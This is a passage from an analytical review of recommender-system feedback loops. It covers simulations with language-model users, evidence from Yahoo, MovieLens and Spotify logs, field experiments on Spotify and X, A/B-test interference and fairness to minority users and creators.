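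Simulations with a fixed catalogue leave out the people who make the items. *T-RECS* extends the simulation of Chaney and colleagues with creators who start out making all kinds of items and then make more of whatever users just chose. Each creator's output became steadily narrower even when the system recommended items at random, so here too narrowing can happen without a recommendation algorithm. Output narrowed more under popularity-based and social recommendations, which suggests that the algorithm affects how much it narrows. The results varied widely between runs, and narrowing was measured for each creator separately, so a market full of specialists could still offer plenty of variety.

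### Language models as simulated users

Most of these simulations assume that users' tastes don't change. *Algorithmic Drift*, a 2024 framework by Erica Coppolillo and co-workers, is meant to measure how repeated recommendations shift users' behaviour. Other researchers have replaced hand-written choice rules with language models, hoping these will react more like people.

In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) give each simulated user an age, an occupation and a personality that fit a real person's rating history, along with a memory of what the user has seen and liked. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then decides what to watch and how to rate it. In one experiment, 50 simulated users used a system that recommended only action and horror films, and rated 500 random films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. Their ratings of action and horror films tended to rise, particularly after 20 pages, while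 very different genres generally got lower ratings.

Bougie and Watanabe see this as a replication of the exposure effect, in which people come to like what they encounter often. It would support the models in which interest reinforces itself. But the agent's memory goes into the prompt, and after 50 pages it is full of action and horror films. A language model asked to act as someone with that history may well infer that the person likes horror, which would be a simpler explanation. The experiment didn't compare the agents with people who had seen the same lists, and Bougie and Watanabe say the effect needs further validation.

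Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias* that common recommendation models rank AI-generated items higher, a tendency they call *source bias*. When the models were retrained on simulated clicks, this bias grew as clicks on AI-generated items increased. Recommendation quality could decline once such items dominated the catalogue. This loop resembles the one behind popularity bias, but it could also affect new items, which have no popularity yet. How fast source bias would grow on a real platform depends on whether people click on AI-generated items as readily as the simulators do.

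Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agentic Feedback Loop Modeling Improves Recommendation and User Simulation*, report a loop that seems to do the reverse. One language-model agent recommends an artist and gives a reason. A second agent, playing the user, accepts the recommendation or explains why it doesn't. This exchange lasts up to four rounds. On Last.fm data, recommendations from the second round onwards included more of the less popular artists. Accuracy also improved. When built on one standard model, the system picked the right artist out of 20 candidates 38% of the time, compared with 32% for the recommending agent alone.

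This doesn't contradict the other simulations, because here the agents negotiate over a single recommendation and remember what they said, but no model retrains on the outcome and no other user is affected. The shift may also be partly due to how the candidates were chosen. Nineteen of the 20 were random artists, most of them presumably obscure, so once the user agent has turned down a well-known name, the remaining options are likely to be less popular. Still, an explained refusal gives a system more information than a missing click does.

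### How well simulated users match real ones

Researchers have done little to check the simulations with hand-written rules against real behaviour. Barlacchi and colleagues use real data for when and how much people consume, but not for what they choose. In their 2025 paper, they call for validation with long-term data and note that the choice rule ignores price, brand loyalty and the wish for something new. Their existing data should allow a partial check. The Amazon records show what these customers bought during the simulated months, so one could test which adoption rate, if any, reproduces the real trend in variety.

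Bougie and Watanabe gave each agent 20 films, half of which its human counterpart had interacted with, and the agents sorted 79% of them correctly into those the person had and hadn't interacted with. The agents' ratings of MovieLens films were off by about 0.5 stars, compared with 1.2 for matrix factorization. This gap probably overstates the agents' advantage, since several standard methods had errors of around 0.85 stars on the MovieLens sample that Jannach and colleagues used. In another test, a language model judged how human the agents seemed.

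The most convincing check used 55 past experiments on a food recommendation service. The agents' behaviour tracked more closely how many pages real users had visited than that of two earlier kinds of language-model agent. When the agents were used to choose the system's settings, real users visited 3.87 pages on average, compared with 3.21 under the old settings and 3.26 under settings chosen using a standard accuracy measure.

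These checks only cover what people do over a few pages. A simulation of the feedback loop needs agents whose tastes change over months as a person's would, and the checks don't test for that. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, and agents built on current models may behave differently. A stronger model could imitate people better, but it could also be better at inferring from its prompt what a horror fan is supposed to say.

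## What the records of live platforms show

Platform logs record what real people watched, played and rated over months or years, so findings based on them don't depend on whether simulated users behave realistically. But the logs show only what people did with the items they came across, not what they would have done without the recommendations. The Yahoo survey that demonstrated selection bias provided some of this missing information.

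### Chosen songs and random songs

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, studied users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, in August and September 2006. 35,786 people took part, and most of the analysis covers 5,400 who already had at least ten ratings on record. Each participant rated ten songs that the researchers picked at random from a set of 1,000. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had given to songs from the set during normal use.

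Ratings of four and five stars were far more common in normal use than in the study because of which songs people had rated. In about 1,700 cases a participant rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings generally agreed, so people had not simply become harsher for the study.

The researchers used another group of 400 participants to estimate how likely a rating was to be on record, depending on its value:

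| Rating the user would give | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is on record | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

If a listener would give one star to a fifth of all songs, two stars to another fifth, and so on up to five stars, their true average rating would be 3.0. With these chances, the recorded average would be about 4.4.

The study also asked people how often they rated the songs they heard. For songs they loved, 94% said "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. If those answers are accurate, hated songs should be well represented in the ratings, but a one-star rating was only a sixteenth as likely to be on record as a five-star one. The most likely explanation is that people rarely heard songs they hated, because their earlier ratings influenced what their personal station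 played. Most of the gap would then be exposure bias, and persuading people to rate more of what they hear would do little to close it.

Popularity may also contribute to the surplus of high ratings. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* that this surplus can arise even if people don't favour songs they like when choosing what to rate, provided they rate popular songs more often and those songs are better liked. They see this association in the Yahoo data, but still use the data to test corrections because random ratings are scarce.

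The skew made predictions less accurate. Marlin and colleagues trained a model on ratings from normal use and tested it on the random songs. Its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average when it did not account for how the ratings came to be recorded, and by 0.71 when it used the chances in the table. Making the uncorrected model more complex improved its fit to the recorded ratings but slightly worsened its predictions for the random songs.

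The participants were volunteers, and the study provides little evidence about obscure music because every song already had at least 500 ratings. It also took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether the skew grew as the system retrained. But the problem isn't unique to Yahoo. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) notes that rating collections, such as the MovieLens datasets, are typically by-products of a running recommender.

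### Narrowing tastes on MovieLens

In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Tien Nguyen and colleagues used MovieLens records to follow users over time. "Filter bubble" is Eli Pariser's term for the isolation from different views and content that personalization might cause. According to Nguyen's (2014) blog post about the work, the team discarded each user's first 15 ratings, which new users give to films that MovieLens selects. They also discarded ratings from the following three months, when many people enter films they saw before joining, and divided the rest into blocks of ten.

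The "following" group consisted of users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and the "ignoring" group consisted of those who never took any. The researchers left out everyone in between. They compared the variety of films at the beginning and end of each user's history, using user-written tags to judge how similar the films were.

The system's recommendations became slightly narrower as people rated more films. The films people rated also became more alike, but less so among those who followed recommendations than among those who didn't. Nguyen concludes that narrowing is a natural part of developing preferences and that recommenders can counteract it.

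Followers also rated films more positively. The recommendations may have been good, but anchoring could also have raised followers' ratings, because MovieLens displays predicted ratings and mostly recommends films with high predictions.

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, offer an explanation for why people's choices narrow without a recommender. In their model, people don't know how much they will enjoy a film until they watch it, but each film they watch tells them something about similar ones. Suppose Joe has no particular expectations and enjoys a war film 0.5 points more than an average film. In the paper's example, he then expects to enjoy the most similar films 0.25 points more than average and a less similar one only 0.125 points more. He is also less uncertain about the similar films, so if he dislikes risk enough, he would choose one of them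 next even if the first film had disappointed him.

In the model, recommendations give a user information about films far from those he knows, so his choices become more varied. But everyone receives some of the same information, which makes different users' choices more alike. These two effects would produce the pattern on MovieLens, but that doesn't show that the model is the right explanation. In simulations by Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), recommendations based on past consumption also made users more alike, but did not significantly change how varied each person's choices were.

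### Variety and algorithmic listening on Spotify

Data from Spotify seem to show the opposite. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users over 28 days in July 2019. They distinguished between plays that users chose themselves, for example by searching or using their own playlists, and "programmed" plays, such as those from personalised playlists and radio stations generated from one song.

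They did not rely on the Gini coefficient, which treats someone who splits their time between two Beatles songs the same as someone who splits it between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Instead, they described each song by 40 numbers, derived from which songs appear together in playlists, and calculated

score = average similarity between each song played and the user's average song

Two unrelated songs played equally often give a score of about 0.71, and near-identical songs give one close to 1, so a higher score means *less* variety.

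For the vast majority of users, the programmed plays were less varied than the plays they chose themselves. Users whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 relied relatively more on their own collections and playlists, and less on programmed listening, than users whose listening narrowed. Most people changed little, however. The correlation between users' variety scores was 0.72 for consecutive months and 0.56 over a full year.

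People with varied listening were also more likely to stay. Among the least active subscribers, those with the narrowest listening left within a year at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, compared with 5 points above it for those with the most varied listening. Among the most active users of the free version, those with the most varied listening became paying subscribers at a rate 35 percentage points higher than those with the narrowest. Anderson and colleagues say that variety may not cause these differences, since a love of music could explain both varied listening and loyalty.

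They are equally careful about the effect of recommendations, because people may search when they want something different and use a personalised playlist when they want more of the same. A radio station that starts from one song is also meant to play similar songs, so its narrowness is little evidence that it narrows a person's listening overall. Someone who replaces ten plays of one favourite album with ten varied songs from such a station has broadened their listening, even if the station is narrower than the rest of what they play.

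This may also reconcile the Spotify and MovieLens results. The main Spotify comparison is between two kinds of listening by the same person, while the MovieLens study compares how two groups of people changed. Recommended songs could be more alike than self-chosen ones even if the tastes of people who follow recommendations narrow more slowly than other people's.

*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption*, a 2020 working paper, reports that people listen to a wider range of music after they adopt Spotify. This by itself makes any two listeners more likely to have artists in common. For example, if two people each pick 10 artists at random from 100, they share one on average, and if each picks 20, they share four. After adjusting for this, the paper finds that adopters' listening became less similar to other people's, and that the effect grew over time. But Spotify gives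 people a huge catalogue as well as a recommender, so the change could come from either.

### Why logs rarely settle the cause

Suppose a film service wants to know whether its recommendations narrow people's tastes, and imagine that they actually have no effect. There are two types of viewer. Over a year, adventurous viewers lose 2 points on some scale of variety and settled viewers lose 6, whatever the service recommends. Adventurous viewers are more willing to try its suggestions:

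| | Adventurous | Settled | Average loss of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow recommendations | 70% | 30% | 3.2 |
| Ignore recommendations | 20% | 80% | 5.2 |

In the log, followers' tastes narrowed less than non-followers', as on MovieLens, even though the recommendations had no effect. Matching followers with non-followers who had equally varied tastes at the start might not remove this misleading 2-point difference, because an adventurous viewer and a settled one can start with the same variety and their tastes can still change differently afterward. Data from more users would only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

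If the service instead compared followers with their own earlier behaviour, it would find a loss of 3.2 points and might blame the recommendations for an effect of experience. Age complicates this further. On Spotify, listeners aged 45 and over had less varied self-chosen listening than those aged 18 to 24, but more varied programmed listening. A single month of data can't show whether people change this way as they age or whether the generations have always differed.

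Now suppose the recommendations do have an effect, but the service changes its algorithm in June. The old version narrowed tastes by 3 points in six months, and the new one widens them by 3. The log for the whole year shows no overall change, even though both versions had an effect. Aligning users by number of ratings, as the MovieLens study did, can hide such a change in algorithm, because two people may reach their twentieth block under different versions.

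People leaving a platform can also distort the results. On Spotify, specialists were more likely to leave, which could make the remaining audience's listening look more varied even if no individual's listening changed. Following the same people over time avoids that mistake, but the results then apply only to those who stayed.

Some of these problems are easier to fix because a platform can record which algorithm produced each list and which users left. But it usually can't observe everything that makes someone inclined to follow recommendations, so a later study of podcasts at Spotify assigned recommendations at random.

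### Recovering ratings from a single table

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to recover the ratings users would have given without the recommender from nothing but the final table of ratings. As they acknowledge, this is impossible without strong assumptions, because any given rating could reflect the user's own taste or the system's influence. They make five:

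1. The recommender predicts ratings from similarities between items, and when a user accepts a recommendation, the prediction feeds into the recorded ratings.
2. An average probability of acceptance can stand in for users' individual decisions, which nobody knows.
3. Each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, would be roughly the same without the recommender.
4. A single constant, α, between 0 and 1, describes how strongly the feedback carries over from one round to the next.
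5. The feedback is weak enough that its effects shrink with every round.

The method splits the table into broad patterns of taste, such as a liking for war films, and measures the strength of each. The assumptions then imply

recorded strength = true strength / (1 − α × true strength²)

When α = 1, a pattern with a true strength of 0.1 has a recorded strength of 0.101, one of 0.5 has 0.67, and one of 0.9 has 4.7. Because feedback exaggerates the strongest patterns most, the method shrinks them most when it estimates true strengths from the recorded ones.

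Sinha and colleagues then score each dataset by the share of ratings that the recommender seems to have influenced. Jester, a set of joke ratings that they treat as free of recommendations, scored 0.04 to 0.05. Netflix scored 0.27, and three MovieLens datasets of increasing size scored 0.28, 0.30 and 0.38. The artificial music market of Salganik and colleagues scored 0.11 with weak social influence and 0.15 with strong influence. Within Netflix, the first season of a television show usually scored higher than the second, which makes sense because people who have finished one season hardly need a recommender to find the next.

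These results are plausible, but they don't show that the method recovers true preferences. It worked well on simulated data, where the researchers knew which ratings came from recommendations, but they had simulated the type of recommender that the method assumes. On real data, they set α to 1 rather than estimating it, because that value separated the two kinds of rating most clearly. They attribute the rising MovieLens scores to feedback accumulating over time, but the three datasets also differ in their users, their films and how many patterns the calculation kept.

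The beer-review site BeerAdvocate scored 0.22, higher than the music market with strong social influence. Sinha and colleagues were surprised by the high scores for alcohol and suggest that features such as a wine's age or a beer's strength affect many people's ratings in similar ways. If so, ordinary agreement in taste can look like a recommender's influence. This would also weaken their inference that Netflix's recommendations matched users' tastes better than MovieLens's did, which they based on Netflix's lower score.

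The third assumption is also doubtful, since a good recommender should lead people to films they rate more highly than those they would have found alone. Even a perfect reconstruction would leave some of the bias that Marlin and colleagues found, because the ratings people would have recorded without the recommender would still overrepresent what they chose for themselves.

### Asking people what they expect

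Another approach is to collect the information that ordinary logs lack. In *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) describe a row they added to the MovieLens homepage from March 2023 to May 2024. They showed users eight films at a time and asked them to predict their ratings for those they hadn't seen and to say how sure they were. Some of the films came from the system's top picks for that user. The dataset also includes full logs of the recommendations these users saw.

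With such data, researchers can estimate what someone would have watched without recommendations and check whether seeing a recommendation changes what they expect. The answers also help explain why someone hasn't watched a film. Joe may skip a romance because he is sure he would dislike it, or because he doesn't know whether he would enjoy it. A recommendation is more likely to be useful in the second case.

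The users who answer are not a random sample, so their answers introduce another form of selection bias. Researchers can measure some of it because the dataset also records every request that a user ignored.

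## Field experiments and audits on live platforms

A platform can learn how recommendations affect its users by changing the recommendations for a random selection of them. The groups being compared then have about the same mix of adventurous and settled viewers, so any later difference in behaviour comes from the change or from chance. These field experiments record the choices of real customers, but most last only a few weeks.

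### A retailer with and without recommendations

In August 2013, one of the five largest retailers in North America tested recommendations on its Canadian website for two weeks. Lee and Hosanagar analysed the behaviour of 1,138,238 users in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017; final version 2019). About 77% of these users saw no recommendations. The rest were split into two groups and saw a panel of products, usually six, chosen by collaborative filtering whenever they opened a product page. One group saw products that people who viewed the item had also viewed, and the other saw products that people who bought the item had also bought.

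Both panels made purchases more concentrated, especially the purchase-based one. With that panel, the best-selling of the shop's 963 narrow product categories made up 5.6% of all purchases, compared with 2.2% in the control group, and the top five made up 14.5%, compared with 10.0%. Products at every level of popularity sold more than they did without recommendations, but popular ones gained most, so niche products lost market share even though their sales rose.

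The effect on individual shoppers is less clear. Lee and Hosanagar found no consistent change in individual diversity, but their measure could hardly have detected one. They calculated each person's Gini coefficient over all categories, including those the person never bought from. Someone who buys from one of 963 categories scores 0.9990, and someone who buys equally from two scores 0.9979, so the score depends mostly on how many categories a person buys from. Most buyers bought only one item during the test. Barlacchi and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for the diversity paradox, but it firmly supports only the part about collective diversity.

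Lee and Hosanagar also found that, with the purchase-based panel, the five best-selling categories each shared buyers with about 52 other categories on average, up from 36. They attribute the increase to recommendations leading people to new kinds of product, but leading similar people to the same ones.

### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, report nearly the opposite pattern. They studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the platform. From 18 April to 2 May 2019, all of them saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For about half, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their gender, age group and country.

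Personalised recommendations raised the number of podcast streams per user by 29%, mainly because more people tried a podcast at all. To measure individual diversity, the researchers used *Shannon entropy*:

entropy = −Σ s × ln(s)

where s is the share of a person's listening in each of 13 categories. Someone who divides their time equally between comedy and sport scores 0.69, someone who divides it 90 to 10 scores 0.33, and someone who sticks to comedy scores 0. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalised recommendations. At the same time, listeners became less like one another, and the Gini coefficient of streams across the top 1,000 podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642.

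The fall in entropy may partly reflect who played something, because the personalised row attracted people who would otherwise have played nothing, and they may have narrower interests. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played something with or without the personalised row. Entropy fell for them too, though the estimate relies on a model that uses only age, gender and length of membership to identify them.

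The results differ from the retailer's partly because the retailer compared recommendations with none, whereas Spotify compared them with a list of hits. Giving everyone of the same age, gender and country the same ten hits is bound to concentrate listening, so almost any personalised system would look more varied by comparison. Neither experiment shows how personalised podcasts compare with no recommendations. Holtz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen on a news website, in which personalisation narrowed what each person read, even in sections of the site that weren't personalised.

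### After the podcast test ended

Holtz and colleagues followed the same users until 17 July. The effects on streams and on both kinds of diversity shrank quickly after the test, and some disappeared. The researchers take this as a sign that a short exposure to personalised recommendations does not change long-term habits.

Only about three weeks of the follow-up show what happened without the personalised row. Spotify gave the row to all users in late May, so from then on the two groups had the same recommendations and would be expected to converge anyway. The treatment was also light, since the row vanished as soon as a user played or followed a podcast. Spotify had fixed each user's recommendations before the test and did not update them, so there was no feedback loop.

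### Films that could have been recommended

Researchers can also randomise items instead of people. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, did this on MovieLens between March and October 2021, with 1,006 users in the main analysis. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them in threes with nearly equal predictions. They randomly assigned one film in each trio to a set eligible for recommendation, one to a set eligible only for survey questions, and one to a control set.

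In trios of films where at least one had appeared in a survey or a recommendation, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the survey-only films and 3.2% of the films in the recommendable set. Recommending a film therefore had a much larger effect than reminding people that it exists, which had only a small one. Across all 750 films, many of which never appeared in either, the extra effect of recommendation was less than half as large.

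This is direct evidence for exposure bias. Two films that a user would probably like equally well have very different chances of entering the data if the system can recommend only one of them. However, the comparison may somewhat exaggerate how much recommendations increase total viewing. If a user watches a recommended film instead of one from the control set, the gap between the sets grows by two films while the user's total stays the same.

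The surveys asked users what rating they expected to give unseen films and how sure they were. On average, a recommendation changed neither answer. When users had been very unsure, their expectations did move towards the system's prediction, but according to the published estimates, the gap closed by only about 0.06 stars even at the highest level of uncertainty. The true effect is probably larger, because users convinced by a recommendation often watched the film, which removed them from the comparison. Recommendations also raised the chance that users opened a film's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%.

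In a later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues again conclude that recommendations work more by informing people about items than by making them aware of them. Neither version tests preference pollution, since a user may still rate a film honestly after a prediction has changed their expectations of it.

### Fewer borderline videos on Facebook

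Kalimeris and colleagues tested a remedy for preference amplification on a large video recommender. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) describe the test in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, a post on Facebook's research site. The system ranked videos with borderline nudity lower for users who had consistently seen many of them. These users then saw fewer such videos, and their overall engagement rose by 2%.

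If users had wanted so many of these videos, engagement would probably have fallen. The rise suggests that the system had been recommending more of them than was best for engagement, let alone for users' tastes. However, the post doesn't give the number of users or the length of the test, and a change of content can attract attention for a while just because it is new. The post also doesn't report whether users became less interested in borderline videos, which a test of amplification would need to measure.

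### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on persistence. The researchers randomly assigned American users of the social network X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The algorithmic feed selects and orders posts, including posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, while the chronological feed shows the latest posts from followed accounts. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological feed, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

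People who switched on X's algorithmic feed used the platform more than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their views on policy priorities and current events moved in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, but their party allegiance and feelings towards the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Its estimated effect on the index was +0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04, which is precise enough to rule out a full reversal of −0.12.

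The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed, and that those accounts still determine what appears in the chronological feed. Of the users who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The team also used data from participants who ran a browser extension to compare the chronological feeds that people in each group saw or would have seen. The feeds of those who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

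Recommenders treat a follow as an explicit statement of taste. If the algorithm prompted the follow, the resulting preference bias stays in the data after the algorithm is removed, and any later system trained on follows will learn from it.

But the experiment did not follow anyone through both changes, from chronological to algorithmic and back. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from the difference between two sets of users, and those who had chosen the chronological feed may have been unusual to begin with. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out unmeasured traits, such as a stronger desire for control.

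The effects lasted on X but faded on Spotify, even though podcast follows rose by 51% during the Spotify test, so following something is evidently not enough to make the effects last. One possible explanation is that X users keep seeing new posts from the accounts they follow, whereas podcast listeners have to decide to press play. The experiments also measured very different outcomes, political opinions on X and podcast listening on Spotify, and the X experiment ran for seven weeks, compared with two for Spotify.

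### What tests of switching off can miss

If a recommender's influence persists, an experiment that only removes the recommender will underestimate that influence. Gauthier and colleagues make this point about a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw different political content, but their attitudes did not detectably change. This result shows that a few months without the algorithm made little difference to people who had already used it, possibly for years, but the study could not measure the effect of that earlier use.

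The same problem affects experiments in which each person tries both versions. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) observed Twitter users for a week, then gave them one week on the algorithmic feed and one on the chronological feed. The algorithm reduced the amount of news they saw and seemed to make it politically more moderate, but users' perceptions changed less than the content did. If someone follows new accounts during the algorithmic week, posts from those accounts can still appear in a later chronological week, which makes the two weeks more alike. Short treatments may also end before they have an effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bases its conclusion on experiments on a YouTube-like platform, and the result may not hold for longer exposure.

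Changing a feed can shift some attitudes within days if the change targets those attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days. Moving them down cut exposure to them by 91%. Users' feelings towards political opponents changed, although Gauthier and colleagues found no such change from switching the whole algorithm on or off.

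### Automated accounts

In an *audit*, researchers test a recommender from outside, often using automated accounts whose behaviour they control. These accounts serve the same purpose as Yao and colleagues' simulated users without preferences.

*Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes Twitter accounts that differed only in the first source they followed. Accounts that started with a right-leaning source kept seeing and posting conservative content, while those that started with a left-leaning source tended to drift towards the centre. The first source had a lasting effect, much as early downloads did in Salganik and colleagues' music market. But the accounts were also responding to other people on the network, so the audit doesn't separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of those interactions.

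Audits of YouTube have produced conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) summarises one that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users, and two that found the system favoured mainstream videos over radical ones. One of those two also found that sad videos gradually gave way to happier ones along a trail of recommendations.

An automated account keeps following its rule for choosing videos when a person would get bored or search for something else. Researchers could reduce this problem by copying a real user's viewing history into several accounts, having each choose from the recommendations by a different rule, and comparing the results with what the person went on to watch. If the accounts drifted towards extreme videos and the person didn't, the person's own choices would have prevented the same drift.

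### How shared training data hides the loop

Platforms usually test a new algorithm with an *A/B test*, in which one random group of users gets the old version and another gets the new one. The test relies on neither group affecting the other. But if both versions train on data from all users, each group's behaviour influences the other's recommendations, a problem statisticians call *interference*.

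Suppose a film service divides its users equally between two algorithms. The old one recommends hits in the same proportion as they appear in the latest training data. The new one recommends ten percentage points more. Half of what people watch comes from recommendations, and the other half, which they find for themselves, always consists of 50% hits. The table gives the share of hits in each group's viewing:

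| Round of training | Old algorithm, shared data | New algorithm, shared data | Old algorithm, own data | New algorithm, own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 56.3% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 56.9% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Many | 52.5% | 57.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% |

With shared data, the gap between the groups is five points in every round, however long the test runs. The feedback loop affects both groups, because hits watched under the new algorithm also enter the old one's training data. An analyst who saw the steady gap would wrongly conclude that the new algorithm has a constant effect and no feedback loop. If the service adopted the new algorithm for everyone, the share of hits would eventually be ten points higher than under the old one, twice the difference measured in the test.

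The retailer's experiment had a version of this problem. It recalculated the similarities between products every three days, using data from the whole website. Since 76% of purchases during the test came from people who saw no recommendations, the system learned mostly from shoppers it had not influenced. Once everyone sees the panels, most new data will come from shoppers it has influenced, and concentration could increase further, though the two-week test could not measure how much.

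Interference can also make a good algorithm look useless. Suppose the new version explores by occasionally recommending films with few ratings. Its users get some bad suggestions, but their ratings correct errors that would otherwise remain. If the two algorithms share data, the old algorithm's users get the better predictions without the bad suggestions, so the test shows the drawbacks of exploration but few of its benefits.

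### Giving each group its own data

The remedy is to train each version only on its own users' behaviour. The last two columns of the table show the result for the film example, where the gap reaches its full size. The separation has to cover everything the system learns from, including popularity counts and lists of trending items. The groups should also supply equal amounts of data, because a model that learns from 5% of users will probably make worse predictions than one that learns from 95%, regardless of which algorithm is better. Even with equal groups, each model has only half the data it would have after a full launch, so the effect may then differ somewhat from the one measured.

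A platform could instead assign whole countries to one version or the other, each with its own model. This also keeps most friends and local trends within the same group. But there are few countries and their tastes differ, so chance differences between the groups could easily hide a moderate effect.

Twitter has shown that a platform can run an experiment for years. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) used one that had been running since June 2016, with 1% of accounts in a control group without algorithmic recommendations and 4% in a treatment group. Accounts stayed in the same group permanently. But the control group still used a platform that the algorithm had shaped. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the same point about the Facebook and Instagram study, explaining that if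 an algorithm rewards certain posts, people may write more of them, and everyone sees those posts whichever feed they use.

To measure the feedback loop itself, a platform would need to compare two groups of users served by the same algorithm. Chaney and colleagues' simulation compared a model trained once with one retrained every round, but on a real service a model that is never retrained soon lacks data on new releases. A fairer comparison would retrain both models equally often, one on data from the users it serves and the other on data from an equally large set of users who get no personalised recommendations. Any growing difference between the two groups' choices would then reflect the effect of training the first model on choices it had influenced. The people who supply the uninfluenced data would get a worse service, and the platform would have to withhold personalised recommendations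 from enough of them for months.

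## Who bears the effects: fairness to users and creators over time

A change to a recommender can help users on average and still harm some of them. If 90% of users find 2% more films they like and the other 10% find 10% fewer, the average rises by 0.8%. Most field experiments report averages like this one, so they reveal little about small groups of users, or about the people who make the films and songs.

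### Fairness to users and fairness to creators

User-side fairness means the system serves each group of users equally well. Item-side fairness means each group of items, or of the people who make them, gets a fair share of exposure. A music service could predict every listener's taste perfectly and still recommend few songs by women, if its listeners mostly prefer men's.

Yao (2021), in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Mitigating Unfairness in Recommender Systems*, measures user-side fairness by how far a group's average predicted ratings deviate from its average true ratings. For one film and two groups, A and B, this gives

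gap = | (prediction for A − true rating by A) − (prediction for B − true rating by B) |

Suppose women would give a film 4.0 stars on average and the system predicts 3.4, while men would give it 3.0 and the system predicts 3.1. The errors are −0.6 and +0.1, so the gap between them is 0.7 stars. Predicting 3.25 for both groups would widen the gap to 1.0, because the groups differ about this film. Yao rejects equal predictions as a standard of fairness for this reason. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the system serves both groups well, since it may be equally wrong about both.

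On the item side, Mansoury (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, uses a simple count. An item that appears in the lists of two users out of 100 has an exposure of 2%. Other measures give more weight to the top of the list, as NDCG does. Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, compare groups by

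average exposure = (sum of 1 / log(position + 1) over the group's places in the list) / (number of members in the group)

For example, a recommender might fill a three-place list from six musicians, four men and two women. With a base-2 logarithmic discount, the three places give exposure of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. If two men come first and a woman third, the men's average exposure is 1.63 / 4 = 0.41 and the women's is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. The system could equalise these averages by randomly varying the order, with the woman first about 42% of the time and third the rest.

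### How a minority loses ground

Collaborative filtering works best for people who resemble many other users. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a system that fills the empty cells of the ratings table with the simplest pattern that fits the recorded ones. If a small group likes items that the majority ignores, that pattern may give those items a predicted rating of zero. The system then stops recommending them, even to people who would love them, and the hot stove effect makes the mistake permanent. The proof assumes a system without exploration and a minority whose tastes are sharply separate from the majority's, though the paper argues that the same can happen when tastes partly overlap.

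Poor recommendations may also drive people away, which leaves the system with still less data about their group. An invented example shows how quickly this could work. A service has 900 users with one kind of taste and 100 with another. Prediction errors typically shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so suppose that the share of a group that leaves each year is 3 divided by the square root of its size, and that nobody joins:

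| Year | Large group | Small group | Small group's share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 810 | 70 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 725 | 45 | 5.8% |
| 3 | 644 | 25 | 3.7% |

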